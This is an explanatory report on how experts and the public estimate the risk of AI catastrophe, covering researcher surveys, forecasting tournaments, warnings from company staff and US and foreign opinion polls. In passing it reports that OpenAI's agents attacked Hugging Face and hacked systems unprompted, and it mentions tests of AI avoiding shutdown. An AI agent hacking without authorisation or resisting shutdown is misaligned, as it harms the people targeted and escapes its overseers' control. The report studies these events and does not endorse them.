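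A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access closer to this. METR will have at least eight weeks, may examine records from outside the period of the incidents, and can talk to employees who are free to share confidential information.

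The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to trace misbehaviour to the training that produced it, judge whether the developer's remedy would work, and ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not take up these questions at OpenAI, and more time would help with them.

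## How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The incidents of 2026 are too few to show how often agents misbehave, and no AI has yet caused a catastrophe. Researchers have therefore asked people to estimate the probability of one. The median estimates range from less than 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent, depending on who is asked and exactly what they are asked.

### Surveys of AI researchers

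AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew replies from 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those invited. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who received the most general version of the question, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

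AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability the researchers gave had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. About a quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

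In both years, a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean far above the median. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent and their mean is 16.2 per cent, the same as the real figures for 2023. Without the two highest answers, the mean would fall to 5.5 per cent but the median only to 3.5. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean gives more weight to the worried minority, who may be right, but also to careless high answers.

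It is unclear how firmly researchers hold these views. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. A 10 per cent chance of extinction ought to outrank almost any other worry, so some respondents may not fully believe their own estimates, or may expect the danger to come after that period. They also disagreed about which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, with 34 per cent choosing a faster one and 34 per cent a slower one.

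### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One version asked only about disasters caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its median answer in 2023 was 10 per cent, twice that of the version that asked about AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because the general version includes disasters caused by loss of control. The narrower version probably drew higher estimates because naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

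Another question in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers to divide 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was also 5 per cent, but the mean was only 9 per cent. Having to assign probability to four other outcomes may have kept some people from giving very high answers.

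The general question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to each. Killing everyone is presumably harder than taking control. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, says that a virus can't be assembled by throwing the pieces together and that an attempt would more likely fail. A headline that gives researchers' 10 per cent as the chance of extinction therefore overstates their estimate.

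Estimates are much higher when catastrophe is defined more broadly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Losses of over $100 billion could count as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. The risks also included inequality and environmental harm, which can happen without anyone losing control of AI.

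Even the format of the answer can change people's estimates. Researchers told one group that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000 and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked for percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0 or 1 per cent and would be unlikely to write 5. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which format produces more accurate estimates.

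### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, about half of them experts on various threats to humanity. The rest were *superforecasters*, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Over several months they made forecasts alone and argued in teams, and they could win money for persuading others.

| Who answered | Event | Median |
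|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills at least 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
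| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument changed few minds. Part of the gap may come from how the institute found its participants. About four in ten of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with about one in ten superforecasters.

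The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of structured debate. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The best they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups.

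They disagreed much less about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, the worried group's median was 40 per cent and the sceptics' was 30. Much of their dispute was therefore about how fast AI would change the world. The sceptics also tended to start from how rarely such disasters happen, which can make people slow to recognise a new danger. The worried group tended to start from how this one might happen, and a detailed story can make an improbable disaster seem likely.

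### How earlier forecasts have fared

The tournament also included short-term questions about AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models reached it in July 2025. The experts' forecast was closer, but across all the short-term questions, including those unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no sign that the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the risk of extinction.

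AI Impacts asks researchers for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and had hardly changed by 2022. A year later it was 2047, and by the end of 2024 it was 2042. After moving their forecast by more than a decade in one year, researchers either reacted much too slowly before or are overreacting now. The 2024 respondents also predicted that every occupation would be automated by 2098, 56 years after their date for machines being able to do every task. AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference.

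The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, which it surveyed in April and May 2026 for *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. One question was what might prevent artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, from arriving by 2040. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Timelines don't directly measure danger, but the panel also estimated the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, calls the panel's work the best available attempt at such forecasts. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

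### Who chooses to answer

Most of the researchers whom AI Impacts invites never reply, and those who are worried about AI may be more likely to do so. If they made up 20 per cent of all researchers and were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up about 43 per cent of the sample. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* accepts that an error this large would matter but finds it implausible, because the invitation described the subject only as progress in AI.

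AI Impacts has better evidence against bias in who responded than the vagueness of its invitation. In 2023, about 95 per cent of people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Those who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 per cent, the same as respondents overall. Activists eager to raise the alarm can't account for that figure, though they could still have raised the mean, which is more sensitive to extreme answers.

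Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about their field. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

The 2024 answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It was very plausible to 30.4 per cent of them that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and not at all plausible to 7.8 per cent. The sample is small, and a person can find a risk very plausible while thinking its probability is only 2 per cent.

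### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, agreed that AI could kill everyone and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) instead gives the period as "this decade", which ends several years sooner.

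Others gave higher figures for different predictions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). An average of these statements would be meaningless because they concern different events, periods and conditions.

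Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe are better treated as testimony than as measurements. People who work with unreleased models may have seen something that outsiders haven't, so their alarm is a reason to ask what they saw, but it doesn't make their numbers accurate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thought a 10 per cent chance within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

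The people who worry most are also the most likely to speak publicly. Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown tests, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Palisade acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts and that the group over-represents safety staff, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

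Some critics called the September warnings marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and AI powerful enough to end the world sounds valuable. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. But Coxon had just given up his job, and Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which seems unlikely to attract investors. Employees can also gain from sounding calm if that keeps regulators away. Financial motives are a good reason to discount what any one employee says, but they can't explain the surveys. In 2023, AI Impacts found median estimates of at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia.

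### What the numbers can be used for

Forecasts usually start from *base rates*, or how often similar things have happened before. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, that any estimate should start there, and that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy. However, we can infer little from humanity's survival so far about a machine that nobody has built yet. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, makes a stronger objection when she says that scientific claims must be possible to prove or disprove.

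Waiting would do little to settle which estimates are right. Suppose you think the true risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent. If humanity survives the decade, the chance that the higher figure was right falls only from 50 to 47 per cent, because survival was likely in either case.

AI Impacts still defends asking experts about the risk, because a government that rushes or restrains a technology is already acting on a guess about the future. It recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that need more careful study. They are good enough to refute the claim that AI researchers see no serious danger, and repeating the question can show whether opinion is changing. But agreement on a number adds little evidence when people have read the same polls. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*,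 asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and warns that their answers probably reflect published surveys.

Answers to the usual question also don't show how much any particular measure would reduce the probability of a catastrophe. A researcher might even answer 2 per cent because she expects governments to act in time. The 272 experts gave estimates more useful to governments by rating each risk twice, once on the assumption that practical safety measures were in place. Under that assumption, the number of risks to which they gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. More surveys should collect both estimates, and do so for loss of control specifically. Until they do, an estimate of 5 or 10 per cent is reason enough to fund better evidence. But changing a few words in the question can move the answer from 5 to 10 per cent, so the case for a policy that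 makes sense at 10 per cent and not at 5 may depend on how the question was worded.

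## What the public believes and wants

Wording changes the public's answers even more than it changes the experts'. Three polls taken within a month produced very different figures because the pollsters asked different questions. In September 2026, a Politico poll described in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) found that 17 per cent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73 per cent. In October, 33 per cent told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that AI carried a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

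Polls also blur the differences between believing that the risk is real, ranking it above other worries, favouring a policy, and voting on the issue, though one person can do some of these without the others. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that a quarter of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not count it among their two most important issues.

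### Who asked whom

The most reliable pollsters recruit people at random, for example by writing to addresses drawn from a national list. ABC and its partners used a panel recruited this way, as did the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, whose October poll is reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania also questioned a random panel, then questioned mostly the same people again a few months later. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the two sets of answers.

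Other pollsters use opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys, often for a small reward. The pollsters then give extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in the sample. This method is cheap and often works well, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody has measured, and some people click through surveys without reading them.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours government oversight of advanced AI, used opt-in panels for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and the results by age look odd. Only 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Polls that used random samples found the opposite pattern. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 or over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026)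 also found young adults unusually negative. The questions differed, and the institute surveyed only likely voters, but the conflict is a good reason to trust the institute's totals more than its results by age.

News organisations paid for most of the autumn polls, including the one in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). These organisations benefit from striking results, but have less at stake in any particular policy than think tanks do.

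| Poll | Sponsor | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | News organisations | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, random panel | Which risks of AI are high? | Hacking 73%, job loss 65%, extinction 33% |
| AP-NORC | News agency, research organisation | Published 8 October | Adults, random panel | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
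| AP-NORC | As above | As above | As above | How important is it that government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important, about 80% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | University | Published 30 September | Adults | Are you concerned about a threat to human survival? | Concerned 73% |
| CBS News with YouGov | News organisation | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults, online panel | What should happen to AI development? | Most would slow it, not stop it |
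| Politico/Public First | News organisation | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Pause development or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | University | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults, random panel | How will AI affect the US over ten years? | Negatively 39%, positively 18% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | University | 17 February–20 March | 1,330 adults, random panel | Same question | Negatively 42%, positively 17% |
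| AI Policy Institute | Think tank favouring oversight | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters, opt-in panels | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| The Argument | Magazine | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is AI likely to cause extinction? | Likely 27% |
| Gallup | Business school (Bentley University) | 2026 | Adults, Gallup's panel | Does AI do more harm or good? | More harm 39%, equal 52%, more good 9% |

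### Whether people believe the risk is real

The polls agree more closely when we compare similar levels of belief. In Politico's poll, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and another 20 per cent saw a significant risk. The total of 37 per cent is close to the 33 per cent who saw a high risk in the ABC poll, and not far above the 27 per cent of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely.

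Politico reached its headline figure of 63 per cent by including the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* then described them all as afraid. Some may be, but others may only have been unwilling to rule out the idea.

Questions about concern get higher figures partly because they are ambiguous. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can still be very concerned about it because the outcome would be so terrible. Someone who thinks it far more likely might say he isn't concerned because he sees no point in worrying about what he can't change. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent shows that most Americans don't dismiss the danger, though they may not expect it.

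Leading questions don't account for the public's concern that AI could end humanity. In 2023 the polling company YouGov suspected that its question assumed AI could do so, and that earlier questions about pausing AI had made people more pessimistic. It rewrote the poll to fix both problems, and the results hardly changed. YouGov found that 18 per cent were very concerned and 28 per cent somewhat concerned, while 10 per cent thought it impossible for AI to end the human race.

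### How the fear ranks among other worries

Extinction came last of the five risks that ABC asked Americans about, behind hacking, job loss, greater economic inequality and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Sixty-two per cent saw a high risk of losing that ability, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction, and 54 per cent saw a high risk of greater inequality. The worry about decisions resembles the passive loss of control that the House of Lords Library described, in which people come to rely on systems they no longer check.

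The highest-ranked worry, AI hacking into secure computer systems, is harder to classify because ABC's question covers both criminals using AI to hack and AI hacking without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to ensure human control of AI. This doesn't show that they rank control above other aims, because they rated each aim separately and about as many said the same of protecting workers. People can also consider human control important without thinking it is in danger.

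Surveys that ask about several dangers in the same way give a better idea of how people rank them. When YouGov asked in 2023 about nine possible causes of human extinction, AI came fifth by the share of people at least somewhat concerned. In another YouGov survey, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy.

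The Argument's poll suggests that people who think AI will probably end humanity are hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. About 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, and 25 per cent thought so but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought it likely. Since 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI that high, the rate among everyone else was about one in 18. Rounding makes these figures approximate.

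Jain concludes that these voters don't care. Some may have said "likely" without meaning it, as people do in surveys, but others may care and have more immediate problems. A voter who can't pay her rent this month may reasonably put that ahead of a disaster with no known date. People may also feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job. He also mentioned the killer robots of *Terminator*, and said of AI's future, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

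### How the alternatives decide support for a halt

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. Of these, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology and published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, so it has an interest in showing that the public wants one.

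This figure combines people who want a moratorium with people who want a permanent ban. The institute separates the two groups for "expert-level" AI, a less advanced kind. Forty per cent wanted a halt until such systems were safe and controllable, and 17 per cent wanted nobody ever to build them. Most people who opposed building expert-level AI now would therefore accept it once it was safe and controllable.

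The AI Policy Institute tested a halt against specific alternatives. It asked voters to choose between two approaches at a time:

- Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent.
- Mandatory safety standards beat a ban by 66 to 21 per cent.
- A ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent.

The "ban" was really a moratorium on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Support for it fell from 63 to 21 per cent when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. If everyone who preferred a ban to standards also preferred it to no regulation, then two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation would have preferred standards.

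Voters' views on data centres followed the same pattern. When the AI systems in a local data centre would face no special rules, 57 per cent wanted to ban the centre. Only 38 per cent wanted a ban when the systems would have to meet safety, security and other requirements. The institute described the ban in the same words in both cases.

Support for some kind of halt ranges from about a fifth to four-fifths across the polls:

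| Question | Support for a halt |
|---|---|
| Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? Agree or disagree (AI Policy Institute) | 82% |
| Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe, or never be built? (Future of Life Institute) | 64% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation? (AI Policy Institute) | 63% |
| Pause development, or continue it? (Politico) | 48% |
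| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards? (AI Policy Institute) | 21% |

These questions concern different systems and different kinds of halt, so not all of the variation comes from the answer options. The agree-or-disagree question probably gets the highest figure partly because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements and partly because it offers no other option.

People also support policies that seem to compete. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73 per cent favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent favoured an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37 per cent supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or they may have liked each cautious option when asked about it. Campaigners for either policy could count them as supporters.

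The AI Policy Institute's choices were also flawed, because they favoured mandatory standards. These would require companies to prevent AI from being used to make biological weapons and from evading human control. The no-regulation option made users responsible for any illegal activity, so it is unsurprising that only 8 per cent chose it. The choice between standards and a ban was more balanced, but it still favoured standards, because the question described what they were supposed to achieve without asking whether anyone knew how to achieve it. Advocates of a halt think that nobody does, and a voter who agreed with them might have answered differently.

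Support for oversight depends less on the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about it and found support between 59 and 78 per cent. Pollsters with no obvious interest in the answer got similar results. In the ABC poll, two-thirds of adults, including 54 per cent of Republicans, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults, found that 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's possible risks and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent favoured independent safety standards for AI companies.

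Most Americans therefore want more rules, and many would accept a halt if they thought the alternative was no rules at all. CBS likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Few of these questions mention what people would give up, such as faster medical research, so support might fall once a government proposed a particular law and its opponents described these losses.

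### Whether opinion turns into votes

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without planning to change their own vote. Only 6 per cent of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their top two issues, which is a better guide to how many might base their vote on it.

Voters who do care about AI may not know which party to reward. In the ABC poll, 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 19 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 49 per cent trusted neither. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on a spring survey that asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 24 per cent said she would have done about the same, the largest such share for any issue. Democrats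 and Republicans were 65 points apart on whether she would have done better on AI regulation, a smaller gap than on any of the other issues.

Two-thirds of adults disapprove of how Trump is handling AI, but much of this reflects opinions of Trump himself. In the ABC poll, 92 per cent of Democrats disapproved, while 80 per cent of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved. A better test would ask voters to choose between invented candidates whose positions on AI, taxes, health care and other issues vary at random. Researchers could then see how much support a candidate loses by opposing AI regulation when voters are also weighing other issues. Real elections offer evidence too, though a single issue rarely decides a race.

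### Opinion outside the United States

People in Britain seem at least as uneasy as Americans. In April, King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 or over and found that 41 per cent were afraid of AI, 48 per cent would rather avoid it and only 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. Those who were afraid might fear losing a job, so the survey doesn't measure how many Britons fear losing control of AI. After a series of warnings about AI in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern.

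A survey of 9,000 people bears more directly on human control, though it concerns weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the results, which Ipsos collected in January 2026 in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. The survey described six military uses of AI, lethal and non-lethal, with varying amounts of human control. Support fell as human control decreased, and people in all nine countries were least willing to accept a fully autonomous machine that kills.

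This suggests that the wish to keep people in charge isn't confined to Americans or to democracies. But the questions were about machines following an army's orders, so the survey doesn't measure the fear that AI will escape its makers' control. Contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their own country would need it against dangerous rivals.

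### What changes people's minds

Critics often claim that the extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

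Reading headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. Readers were assigned headlines at random, so the difference in concern is unlikely to come from differences between the people in each group. The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about both dangers at once. Legislators may find it harder to act on both because parliaments have limited time, and experiments on readers can't show how politicians would use that time.

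An audience at Harvard heard a much longer argument in March 2026. Nate Soares, whose pessimistic estimates were part of the theoretical debate, spoke for about 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections and drawing out the argument, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed surveys both before and afterwards.

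According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median had to jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them.

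The event had more effect on newcomers:

| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so the fall among experts means little. The pattern among the rest is plausible, since people who have heard an argument many times have already decided what they think of it.

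The survey can't show how the public would react, because people who spend a weekday evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70 per cent of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

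Kestin and Soares also wrote the study themselves, and had no comparison group of people who stayed at home. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because the speaker they had just heard for an hour plainly wanted them to. It would be more informative to randomly choose which interested people to invite, then ask both the invited and the uninvited for their views again six months later.

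### Whether the 2026 incidents raised fear

The July attack on Hugging Face may have made people more afraid of AI. Testing this requires a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the attack, but Our World in Data says comparable long-run data on AI opinion are rare.

Annenberg provides the best baseline. Its second survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. Between the two surveys, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2), and the share who expected AI to affect the country negatively fell by 2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4). Both changes could easily be chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points over the same months, so the surveys could detect a large change in opinion. If Annenberg repeats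 its questions, it can see what changed after July.

YouGov has been asking Americans for longer how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the rewritten 2023 poll, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, and in November of that year 43 per cent were (YouGov, 2023). A survey summarised in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* found 36 per cent in late 2024, and the Future of Life Institute quotes a YouGov figure of 37 per cent for March 2025. The share rose again later that year (YouGov, 2025), well before any agent attacked Hugging Face.

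By September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity depended heavily on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023. Among conservatives the figure was 44 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in 2023. Both groups could read the same news about the incidents, but Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and people may have followed politicians they trust. Conservatives' concern may also have dipped in 2024, along with the national figure, and risen since. Comparing only 2023 with 2026 would hide such a rise.

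Even the increase among liberals may have little to do with the incidents. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slower pace were also in the news that September. Worries unrelated to rogue agents increased too. In an Associated Press poll described by Common Dreams, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

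Other repeated questions were asked too far apart to settle the matter. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, but this only returned it to about its 2023 level of 40 per cent, so the rise may not be a reaction to a particular event. The Rutgers survey found that 30 per cent were angry about AI, up from 19 per cent in late 2024, but its interviews, which ran from 5 July to 1 August, began before the attack became public.

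Americans were already uneasy before July. A 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI development, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which used interviews from late June, found that concern had grown over the years. The incidents may well have raised public fear, but these polls don't establish that.

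### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered an influential explanation of why some dangers frighten people more than others in "Perception of Risk", an article in *Science* in 1987. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on many scales, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether the damage is immediate. They found that certain ratings tend to go together, and used a statistical technique called factor analysis to reduce the scales to two main factors:

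- *Dread* is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, or think that its risks and benefits fall on different people.
- *Unknown risk* is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to cause harm and poorly understood by science.

Nuclear power scored high on both. In one study, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills a year, but the public's did not. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

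Losing control of AI seems to have the traits that make people dread a risk. It is uncontrollable by definition, it could kill everyone, and nobody has asked the public's permission. The danger is also new, and scientists disagree about it. Slovic's theory would therefore predict strong demand for regulation, and polls show this demand. But the same polls show strong demand for rules on jobs and privacy, which involve much less dread, so the theory may not be needed to explain why people want regulation.

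Dread explains other results less well. If dread determined how people rank dangers, extinction should come near the top, but in the ABC poll it ranked below hacking, job loss and inequality. The question seemed to be about probability, so people may have been judging how likely each danger was. Dread also doesn't explain why so few voters treat AI as a leading issue.

The unknown factor raises a different problem, because AI is now familiar to most people. Rutgers found that 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool and 27 per cent used one every day. Among daily users, 48 per cent were worried about AI, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. Familiarity may reduce worry more than these figures suggest. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54 per cent of people who never used it. But people who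 already like AI are more likely to use it, so using it may not have made them optimistic.

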